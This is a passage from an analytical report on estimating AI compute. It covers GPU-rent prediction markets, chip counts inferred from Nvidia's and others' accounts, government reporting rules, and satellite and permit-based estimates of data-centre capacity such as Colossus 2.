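The proper test is calibration, which means that over many contracts priced at 30 cents, about 30 percent should pay out. This test takes more data than the GPU markets have. The standard error of an observed rate is √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true chance and n is the number of independent events. When p is 0.3, n has to be 84 for a gap of 10 percentage points between the observed rate and the true chance to be twice the standard error. Several contracts on the same chip and week aren't independent, because one jump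 in the index can decide all of them.

Evidence from other subjects is more encouraging. The CFTC's proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) quotes a Federal Reserve paper on Kalshi's economic markets. The paper concludes that their prices may reflect the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives. However, economic contracts, such as those on interest rates, attract many professional traders who watch the same public data, while GPU contracts have few traders and the most relevant data is private.

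### Thin trading, fees and a shared index

Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) gives the usual argument for bigger markets, that more bettors make prices more accurate. When someone pushes the price too high, others profit by pushing it back. In a market with $100,000 in total trading, this correction may come late or not at all. A purchase of a few thousand dollars can move the price, and outsiders can't tell whether the buyer knew something or was guessing.

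Fees keep traders from correcting small pricing errors. With a hypothetical fee of 2 cents on each side, informed traders will buy a contract priced at 30 cents only if they think the chance is above 32 percent, and sell it only if they think the chance is below 28 percent. Between those levels they have no reason to trade, so the price can stay wrong by up to 2 percentage points.

The problem is worse for unlikely outcomes. In August, Polymarket prices implied a 5 percent chance that B200 rents would end 2026 below $3.50. Armani reasonably treats this as evidence that traders did not expect a collapse in rents. The price could have stayed at 5 percent even if traders agreed that the chance was 3 percent, because betting against a collapse means tying up 95 cents for more than four months to win 5 cents. With interest at 4 percent a year and a fee of 1 cent, the bet costs 2.4 cents, so it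 is profitable on average only if the true chance is below about 2.6 percent.

Small bettors on prediction markets tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes. Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth College, told Fortune that some institutions on Kalshi make money from this habit. Low probabilities on these markets are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Prices on the two venues can differ even for the same event. Dune compared Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on the number of US interest-rate cuts in 2025. For most of 347 trading days, Polymarket traders expected 0.2 to 0.4 more cuts than Kalshi traders, until both settled on three. Gaps in the GPU markets could easily be larger, because fewer people are trying to profit from them.

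When Kalshi and Polymarket agree about GPU rents, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because traders can profit from differences between their prices. If a contract costs 30 cents on Kalshi and the opposite side of the same bet costs 64 cents on Polymarket, a trader can buy both for 94 cents and be sure of receiving $1. These trades pull the two prices together even if the traders know nothing about GPUs.

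Agreement between the two venues also isn't independent evidence about actual rents, because both groups of traders are predicting what Ornn will publish. If Ornn's index is wrong, traders on both venues earn money by predicting the error. In May, for example, a contract on an H100 price above $2.75 would have paid out on Ornn's index at its peak, but not on Silicon Data's. ICE's planned futures would not solve this, because they also depend on Ornn. A comparison with CME Group's planned contracts would be more informative.

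### Questions about chips, exports and training runs

Some prediction-market contracts concern chip sales instead of rents. Polymarket has listed contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue and profit margin, which settle on figures the company publishes each quarter and so don't depend on a disputed index. Hardly anyone trades them, however. According to Armani, these contracts and others on the AI revenue of Broadcom, another chipmaker, had together drawn $124,000 by mid-August, compared with $230 million for contracts on what companies are worth.

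Contracts on export policy can mislead readers who ignore the exact wording. In May 2026, the chance that a bill on AI chip export licensing would become law that year fell by 13 percentage points on Kalshi and Polymarket, according to *AI Chip Export Licensing Drops to 29%* from the trade site Prediction Hunt. The site links the fall to a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that export controls had largely backfired. But the Commerce Department withdrew its own proposal for global chip licensing in the same week, so the price change can't show which news traders were responding to.

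The contract covers one bill, and existing export controls can continue without it, so the site's headline overstates the fall when it describes markets as pricing in a "policy collapse". November's restrictions on remote access would have surprised anyone who took the 29 percent as a measure of how strict policy would be.

Money is not essential to forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting website, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which belongs to the US research organisation RAND, ask participants for probabilities and score their accuracy. This suits questions that take years to settle, since nobody has to tie up cash or find a trader for the other side. One common measure is the Brier score:

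Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 70 percent and reports 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 90 percent instead gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, so forecasters do better by reporting what they believe. However, a score doesn't make anyone spend days on research, and a forecaster with private information has less to gain from revealing it than a trader does.

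Questions about the largest training run are hard to word. One example would be whether any developer will train a model with more than 10²⁸ FLOP before 2029. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so question writers have to name an outside estimator such as Epoch AI. Forecasters are then predicting the published estimate, including any error in it. If the estimate were 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and could be wrong by a factor of two, the question would resolve as yes even though the true figure might be 0.6 × 10²⁸. Question writers also have to specify whether compute used for experiments and for generating synthetic data counts towards the total.

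A question about data-centre construction has a similar difficulty, because "one gigawatt" could mean the power of the whole facility or only its IT power, which is about a sixth to a third lower at large sites. Two careful forecasters could therefore disagree about whether a finished building counts as one gigawatt.

These difficulties mean that platforms are slow to build a track record on compute questions. A platform might settle hundreds of questions about elections in the time it takes to settle a few about training runs, and one surprise, such as a chip shortage, could decide all of those few in the same direction. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a platform's compute forecasts are reliable. Forecasters' reasons are often more useful to outsiders than the average probability, because outsiders can check the reasons against company accounts or construction records.

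### Trading by insiders

Trading by insiders could reveal information about compute that outsiders lack. For example, an engineer at a cloud company might know that a very large cluster will open next month and push rents down. If the engineer bets on lower rents, the market's public price moves towards the truth. In a market with few traders, though, outsiders can't easily distinguish that bet from an ordinary gamble.

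Other traders bear the cost of insider trading. A market maker, a trader who constantly offers both to buy and to sell, might quote 30 and 34 cents for a contract worth 32. Each trade with an uninformed customer earns the market maker 2 cents. An insider who knows that the event will happen pays 34 cents for a contract that will be worth $1, so the market maker loses 66 cents. If insiders make up about 3 percent of trades, they wipe out the market maker's profit. The market maker then has to widen the gap between the two prices or leave, which makes the market less informative even on days when no insider is trading.

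The engineer would also be using the employer's confidential information for private gain, and the price movement could alert competitors to the launch date. Some insiders can change the outcome. For example, an employee who decides when a cluster opens could delay the opening to win a bet.

The best-documented examples come from politics. Gabriel Perez, a former White House teleprompter operator, traded contracts on what President Trump would say while he had access to the prepared remarks. In August 2026 the CFTC ordered him to give up $107,539 in profits and pay a $65,000 penalty, and banned him from trading for three years, according to Coin Insider's *CFTC Orders Kalshi to Suspend Trump Mention Markets* (2026). Kalshi helped with the investigation. It has also banned the former congressman George Santos for life for profiting from a bet on his own absence from the State of the Union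 address (Mueller, *More Kalshi politician bans could be coming*, 2026).

On 13 November, the CFTC ordered Kalshi to suspend its contracts on Trump's remarks. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* quotes the agency's concern that such contracts depend on one person's conduct. A contract on when an AI laboratory will finish a training run has much the same weakness, because a small group of employees knows the date and partly controls it. A GPU rental index is harder for one employee to predict, although someone at a company with a large share of the index might know about a price change in advance.

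Prediction market contracts increasingly concern company secrets. Katten and NERA's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026) counted 6,509 contracts that referred to S&P 500 companies on one leading platform in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 149 in all of 2024. Many employees could now bet on things they know from work, and employers that restrict trading in their shares need similar rules for event contracts.

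The CFTC's proposed rule of June 2026 addresses only part of this problem. US law lets the agency prohibit event contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Under the proposal, the agency would weigh factors including a contract's value as information, threats to market integrity and the exchange's ability to police trading. KPMG's *Prediction Markets CFTC Proposal on Public Interest Determinations* lists insiders leaking or exploiting confidential information among the risks.

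An ordinary contract on GPU rents doesn't involve any of the listed activities, so these factors would not normally decide whether an exchange can offer it. The ban on easily manipulated contracts still applies, as do the rules against misusing confidential information, which the CFTC enforced against Perez. A contract on how many chips smugglers bring into China could fall within the proposal, because smuggling is unlawful. Such a market might reveal information that export officials badly need, but it would also let smugglers profit by betting on their own shipments, and there is no public count of smuggled chips to settle the contract.

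## Company accounts and legally required reports

Forecasters estimating how many AI chips exist usually start from company accounts. Listed companies must publish accounts, auditors check the annual figures, and executives face legal penalties for falsifying them. But the accounts are in dollars, and chipmakers rarely disclose how many chips they sold.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

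Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the three months to 26 July 2026. The simplest estimate of its chip sales is:

chips sold = revenue ÷ revenue per chip

Nvidia sold about 3.0 million chips that quarter if we assume a price of $30,000 per chip, or about 1.8 million if we assume $50,000.

The lower price is out of date. Epoch AI uses about $30,000 for an H100 sold in 2023, but by 2026 most of Nvidia's sales were newer Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's price range for the GB300, the Blackwell version that Nvidia sells in large racks, is $38,000 to $49,000.

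Networking sales are the next source of error, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes the switches and cables that join chips together. Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) splits this revenue for the quarter to April into $60 billion for computing and $15 billion for networking. The *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that networking then grew by 18 percent, which puts it at nearly $18 billion in the July quarter and leaves about $71 billion for computing.

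| Revenue counted | Assumed revenue per chip | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| All data-centre revenue, $89.0 billion | $30,000 | 3.0 million |
| All data-centre revenue, $89.0 billion | $50,000 | 1.8 million |
| Computing only, about $71 billion | $38,000 | 1.9 million |
| Computing only, about $71 billion | $49,000 | 1.4 million |

Dividing revenue by a price per chip gives a reliable chip count only if both figures cover the same equipment. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for complete GB300 racks, which include networking equipment. Dividing computing revenue, which excludes networking, by that price would make the chip count too low.

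Nvidia's power figures provide a rough check on estimates of chip sales. The company puts its potential revenue from Blackwell at $25 billion per gigawatt of data centre, and SemiAnalysis equates a gigawatt to about 480,000 GB300s. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $52,000 per chip and sales of about 1.7 million chips in the July quarter. A range of 1.4 to 1.9 million is reasonable, and 3.0 million is much too high. The true figure could be slightly below the range, because computing revenue also includes software, cloud services and ordinary processors.

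### Product mix and dates

Fewer chips can provide more computing capacity. A customer with $10 billion could buy 400,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or about 270,000 GB200s, an earlier Blackwell version, at $37,000 each. A GB200 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the 270,000 GB200s would count as roughly 675,000 H100-equivalents.

This problem returned in the autumn of 2026 with Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. According to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, from Tom's Hardware, nearly a fifth of that came from Vera Rubin, which had begun shipping in August.

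Nvidia doesn't publish a price for a Rubin chip, but we can guess at one from two of its statements. It puts its potential revenue from Vera Rubin at $40 billion per gigawatt, and it expects a planned 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs. Together these imply about $113,000 per chip. That is probably an upper limit, because the $40 billion figure is based on customers also buying Nvidia's networking, ordinary processors and a separate chip for fast inference. The first $20 billion of Rubin sales would represent about 177,000 chips at $113,000 each, or 400,000 at $50,000 each.

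Misreading the word "GPU" can put a chip count off by a factor of two. Each Blackwell package contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting dies. Epoch AI treats his figure as three million chips.

Nvidia's financial quarters also end almost a month after calendar quarters. Spreading each quarter's revenue evenly over its days gives about $85 billion for April to June 2026, 4 percent less than Nvidia reported for its July quarter. The delay between delivery and operation matters more, because some of the July quarter's chips would not have been in use until the autumn. Nvidia has also given some large customers longer to pay for orders that ship over several quarters. The amount customers owed Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion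 in July, so payment dates do not show when chips arrive.

Nvidia has recently made this calculation harder. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* listed computing and networking revenue separately. From the following quarter, its main table instead divided data-centre revenue by customer type, into hyperscalers and a group that includes neoclouds, industry and other businesses. Executives still gave the split between computing and networking aloud in May 2026, but in August they gave only networking's growth rate.

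The new table should help outsiders work out who buys the chips, but its categories can change. In Nvidia's first version, hyperscalers accounted for 54 percent of data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Three months later, Nvidia reclassified one company as a hyperscaler because that company's business model had changed, which raised the group's share for the January quarter to 68 percent. The table doesn't name the company, which bought about $8.4 billion of equipment that quarter.

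### Epoch AI's count of chips sold

In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI applies a more careful version of this method to each chip model for every quarter since 2022. It draws thousands of random combinations of the uncertain inputs, such as prices, to produce a median and a 90 percent interval. Most intervals run from about two-thirds of the median to about one and a half times the median.

Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, more than 10 million of them in that year. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the nine months to October 2026 was $272 billion. If a fifth of that came from networking and the rest from Blackwell chips at the prices above, Nvidia alone sold another 11 to 14 million H100-equivalents. The estimate is rough because some of the revenue came from other chips, but sales in 2026 were clearly far above those of 2025.

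Huang said that Nvidia had shipped four million Hopper chips and three million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper estimate is not fully independent of Huang's figures, because Epoch AI had already raised its assumed Hopper prices partly in response to them. The Blackwell estimate is about 15 percent below Huang's figure, and Epoch AI suggests that it may have used prices that were too high or assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

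Google's TPUs require a longer chain of estimates, because Google designs them and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025, and its executives said that roughly 65 percent came from chips designed for particular customers. Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion of that $13 billion to Google. It then estimates what Google pays per chip:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's profit margin)

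A TPUv7 costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to produce. If Broadcom earns a 60 percent margin, Google would pay $11,500 to $13,750 per chip. The older TPUv6e costs Google about $4,100, so $12 billion would buy about a million TPUv7s or 2.9 million TPUv6es. The TPUv7s would provide about 2.3 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity and the TPUv6es about 2.7 million. These totals are much closer than the chip counts because the price of a TPU is roughly proportional to its speed. Uncertainty about Google's product mix therefore affects estimates of its total compute much less than estimates of its number of chips.

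Epoch AI's largest known error was its January 2026 estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, which it extrapolated mainly from two large data centres. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. The difference equalled about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, or less than 4 percent of the world total. The same error would badly distort an estimate of capacity for Anthropic, the main outside user of these chips.

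The most precise public count is for a very small supplier, the Chinese chip designer Cambricon, whose 2025 annual report lists 117,436 chips sold. Epoch AI excludes small chips for other devices and estimates that about 110,000 were for data centres, equivalent to only about 29,000 H100s. Huawei sells far more AI chips, but the number can't be determined from its accounts, so Epoch AI relies on outside analysts. It estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China.

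Epoch AI's total leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi chips and those of several start-ups. Epoch AI does not track these chips and thinks they would add less than 10 percent. The total also leaves out unsold stock. Nvidia's inventories grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July as it prepared for Vera Rubin. However, the total still includes chips that owners have retired.

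### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI compute by dividing each chipmaker's sales among buyers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Custom chips are the easiest to assign because each has one main buyer. *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about three quarters of Google's compute to TPUs, so its estimate of Google's holdings, the largest of any company's, depends mostly on the Broadcom calculation.

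For Nvidia chips, uncertainty about total sales affects the estimates for every owner at once. Suppose total sales were between 6 and 10 million chips, and company A bought 25 percent and company B 20 percent. A then has 1.5 to 2.5 million chips and B has 1.2 to 2.0 million. The ranges overlap, but A has more chips whatever the total is. Epoch AI warns readers about this effect when comparing owners.

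Epoch AI assigns a sizeable minority of the compute to an "Other" category of owners that it can't break down further. Its figure for Chinese companies excludes smuggled chips, so the data are least complete for the buyers that export officials most want to track. The database records which company owns a chip, not where the chip is. For example, it counts chips in a US hyperscaler's Malaysian data centre as the hyperscaler's.

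### Capital spending and purchase commitments

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the five largest hyperscalers' capex would reach nearly $800 billion that year and $1.3 trillion in 2027. These plans show growth before the chips arrive, but only part of the money is spent on chips.

At $50,000 per chip, $800 billion would buy 16 million chips, but only about a quarter of the capex appears to have gone directly to Nvidia. Its revenue from hyperscalers was $152 billion in the nine months to October 2026, or about $200 billion a year, although the customer groups don't match exactly. The rest of the capex pays for land, buildings, power equipment, other companies' chips and ordinary cloud servers.

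Capex also leaves out chips that hyperscalers rent from neoclouds. Nvidia expected its neocloud partners' installed capacity to grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 8 gigawatts at the end of 2026, partly because hyperscalers were renting capacity to add to their own.

Purchase commitments are amounts a company has agreed to pay suppliers later. Nvidia's rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that $203 billion of the latest figure falls in Nvidia's next financial year, which runs to January 2028. That is about $51 billion a quarter, twice Nvidia's cost of goods sold in the July quarter.

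These commitments are strong evidence that Nvidia expects to sell more, because it would lose money on parts it couldn't use. They don't show that chip production will double, because the commitments also grow when memory costs more, even if the number of chips stays the same. The latest increases were mainly for memory, and Nvidia says memory prices have risen more than it expected.

A customer's order can be more informative if it gives a quantity and dates. Amazon's cloud division agreed to install two million more Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. The agreement doesn't show how deliveries will vary from quarter to quarter.

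Some of Nvidia's sales also depend on its own money. It has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI laboratories and expects laboratories that rely on its financial support to provide about a quarter of its business next year. These chips belong in any count of supply, but the sales are weaker evidence of demand than sales to customers who pay with their own funds or borrow without Nvidia's help.

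### Why announced gigawatts overstate capacity

A data centre can be announced long before it operates, as the Ohio site shows. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that it had secured land, power and buildings for 4.25 gigawatts of capacity at the site, which OpenAI would use. According to Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, the first phase should enter service in Nvidia's 2029 financial year, which begins in early 2028. Anyone who counted the site's 1.5 million GPUs as part of OpenAI's fleet on the day of the announcement would have been at least 17 months early, and probably much earlier for the later phases.

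Delays of this length are normal. SiliconANGLE quotes Huang saying that land, power and buildings are "often two to three years out". Many plans also depend on unsigned contracts. For instance, Nvidia's announced partnerships to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure are still subject to definitive agreements.

Large totals often mix existing capacity with plans. Nvidia says OpenAI's "existing and planned" commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity of all kinds at the end of 2025, so at most a sixth of the 12 gigawatts existed then. The total probably includes the Ohio site. A site owner, a chip supplier and a laboratory can each announce the same gigawatts, so adding up their announcements would count that capacity three times.

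The Ohio figure may also cover the whole facility, in which case only 2.8 to 3.5 gigawatts would be IT power. OpenAI's year-end figures are more useful than any of these announcements because they describe capacity that was already in place on a known date.

### What the US required, and then dropped

For about 15 months, the US government had a legal way to get information that company accounts leave out. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to direct the Commerce Department to require reports on very large AI models and computing clusters.

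Developers had to report if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to cover training plans, security measures, ownership of the finished model's parameters and the results of safety tests. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit throughput would take about 29 days to reach the main threshold.

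Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that was in a single data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. The order did not specify whether these were 16-bit operations, which would put the threshold at about 100,000 H100s, or 8-bit operations, which would put it at about 50,000.

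In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. They would have covered activities under way or planned for the next six months. The proposal kept the two main thresholds but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The department expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The government lost a regular source of information on where the largest clusters were and who was preparing to train on them. The revocation had little direct effect on what the public could learn, because the Defense Production Act generally keeps companies' answers confidential.

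California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. It requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and some facts about each model, but not the amount of compute.

### Training compute under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is now the most important law that requires developers to record training compute. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU have had to keep technical documentation on new models. It must describe the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, the training time, and known or estimated energy use. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

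Developers must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents, which includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. The Act does not entitle these companies to know how much compute was used to train it.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its developer. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models. Outsiders could infer little from the list about how much hardware a developer has, because 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and the Commission can also add models for other reasons.

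Developers estimate the figure themselves. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let them calculate it from hardware use or the model's design, with an error of up to 30 percent. An official comparison of two models could therefore rank them wrongly even if both companies followed the rules.

It is too early to judge compliance. The Act gave the Commission power to fine these developers only from August 2026. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that includes a standard form for the documentation, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still meet the Act's requirements but can use another format for the documentation.

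### Electricity reports from data centres

Energy rules apply to individual buildings, so the reports they require can give more detail than company accounts about where capacity is. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation that implements it, operators must report every year on each data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, enough for only about 390 H100s. The reports include installed IT power, electricity and water use, and several measures of efficiency.

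For each site, European officials therefore receive a figure that outsiders otherwise have to infer from photographs or permits. The public version of the EU database gives only combined figures for each country and for the EU as a whole. The directive requires operators to publish information about their own sites but exempts trade secrets.

The official data also has gaps. Only about a third of the data centres that the Commission thought were subject to the rules took part in the first round of reporting. The reports also don't separate AI chips from ordinary servers, so even a complete database would not show how much AI compute Europe has.

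The US has no comparable national data. In March 2026 the US government's energy statistics agency, EIA (2026), announced pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about the electricity consumption, energy sources, site characteristics and servers of at least one data centre.

EIA confirmed that the pilots were voluntary in its reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had pressed for a compulsory annual survey. Companies could decline to answer, and those that took part could choose which site to report, so the results may not represent the rest of their data centres. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) says the agency planned a mandatory survey once the pilots ended, by 30 September 2026 at the latest. That survey has to go through public notice and comment first, so the end of the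 pilots would not by itself require companies to report.

The agency has reason to move slowly. According to a news report by Kearney, it used emergency powers in 2024 to survey cryptocurrency miners, and stopped after two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive.

A mandatory survey would improve estimates of AI compute only if analysts also knew what equipment each site contained. A data centre that uses one million megawatt-hours a year draws 114 megawatts on average. If that is 60 to 80 percent of its capacity, the site could draw 143 to 190 megawatts at full capacity, about as much as a facility with 100,000 H100s. The same electricity would support roughly twice as much computing capacity with GB300s, but very little AI compute if the site mostly stored photographs and email.

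### Who sees which figures

| Source | The public | Regulators, in confidence | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts of listed companies | Revenue, capex and commitments; rarely chips | More detail if a securities regulator asks | Nothing extra |
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | No company reports | Large training runs; location and power of large clusters | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | List of models with systemic risk | Training compute, time and energy use, on request | Architecture and parameters, but not compute |
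| EU energy rules | National totals and some operators' own figures | IT power and electricity use of each site | Nothing extra |
| EIA pilot surveys | Whatever summary the agency publishes | Answers from companies that chose to respond | Nothing |

Customers can also learn about hardware capacity from their own contracts. A laboratory that rents a whole cluster usually knows which chips it contains and when they will be ready, but a company that only pays for tokens may know neither. Confidentiality clauses can stop both from sharing what they learn.

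Local officials may know more about a planned site than national regulators, because the developer needs land, water and a power connection. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. In Pima County, Arizona, officials signed such agreements over a proposed data centre campus called Project Blue. The county's elected supervisors approved a land sale in June 2025, while officials would not name the intended user. Local journalists then found a county document that identified the user as Amazon's cloud division.

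Developers have a plausible reason for secrecy early on, since landowners may raise their prices if they know a rich company is buying. That reason is much weaker once the company owns the land.

Secrecy can continue long after a site opens. In 2021 The Oregonian newspaper asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres there used. The city sued to keep the figures private, arguing that Google considered them a trade secret. It dropped the case in December 2022 and released the data, which showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water.

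## Satellite images, permits and maps of data centres

Researchers use satellite images and local permits to estimate how much computing capacity a large data centre has and when it will start operating. The building and the cooling machines around it are visible even when a non-disclosure agreement hides who will use the site. The most detailed free source is Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub, a database and map that opened in November 2025.

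### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. If a report names only a county, researchers look for freshly cleared land in satellite images and compare the new buildings with the company's other buildings. They also use AI tools to search permit records for an address. The hub includes a planned data centre only if construction has begun and Epoch AI sees a significant chance that the owner will finish it.

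Satellite images show when a data centre was built. Free pictures from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites arrive roughly every three days and are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI needs commercial images, in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, to count the fans on cooling units. These images can cost thousands of dollars each, so months may pass between them. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

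Epoch AI normally assumes that a data centre building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

Permits add details that images can't show. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power output. Their total output is often close to the site's peak demand, but some of the largest AI sites have much less backup.

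Permit records can also reveal problems before there is anything to photograph. In the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) used official filings to predict that an Oracle campus in New Mexico would have no power until 2029. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but the filings showed the campus depended on a gas pipeline with no approved route.

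The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site can't run more chips than it can cool:

IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It divides the site's total cooling capacity by an overhead factor, which allows for heat from lighting and power supplies, to get IT power. For example, a hypothetical site with 200 chillers of 1.5 megawatts each and an overhead factor of 1.1 would have an IT power of about 273 megawatts. Epoch AI then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers, or 1.4 for other owners, to get the power of the whole facility.

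Sometimes a company discloses which chips it has installed. Otherwise Epoch AI infers the model from what the owner had recently bought, assuming that chips take one quarter to start operating:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power rating of one chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the other parts of an AI server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers.

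Epoch AI estimates cost at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. The cost figures on the map therefore add no evidence about a site beyond the power estimate. If the power estimate is 20 percent too high, the cost estimate will be too.

### Converting a gigawatt into chips

With its share of the server, an H100 needs about 1.27 kilowatts, and the IT overhead raises this to about 1.4 or 1.5. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt supports:

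1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts = about 714,000 H100s

The conversion from power to computing capacity depends heavily on the chip and on what "one gigawatt" means. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, work out at 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, because its Blackwell chips do more work per watt. Its estimates for Amazon's largest site, in Indiana, work out at 1.27 kilowatts. SynMax, a company that sells construction data from satellite images, uses a flat rate of about 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.09 kilowatts each, in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026).

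| Assumption | H100-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|
| The gigawatt is facility power, 1.4 times IT power, and the chips are H100s | 510,000 |
| IT power, H100s at 1.4 kilowatts | 714,000 |
| IT power, same ratio as Amazon's Indiana site | 789,000 |
| Flat rate of 916 per megawatt | 916,000 |
| IT power, same ratio as Colossus 2 | 1,175,000 |

The highest figure is 2.3 times the lowest, although every row describes a "one-gigawatt" site. An analyst who assumed H100s in a building full of Blackwell chips would underestimate its computing capacity by about 40 percent.

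### How far off the estimates could be

Product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be half or double Epoch AI's estimate, partly because fan speed can't be seen. The errors found so far are smaller. For one Google building in Nebraska, Epoch AI's model estimated 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value.

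Epoch AI thinks 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at one gigawatt, that means a range from about 710 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts. This may be slightly optimistic, because Epoch AI fitted the model to some of the same reference data it uses to measure the errors.

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that figure was clearly unrealistic for a building of that size, but they might have missed an error of 50 percent.

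Combining several kinds of evidence is safer than relying on one. For an OpenAI campus in Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building, based on company statements, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147. Few sites are this well documented, so estimates for other sites are probably more uncertain.

### Colossus 2

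Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) follows the site from February 2025, when builders began clearing land. The table's entry for late November comes from a later version of Epoch AI's hub.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Early 2027, forecast | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

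In January 2026 Elon Musk said that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that a satellite image from Epoch AI showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. The image was strong evidence against the claim, because even double that estimate would be well below a gigawatt.

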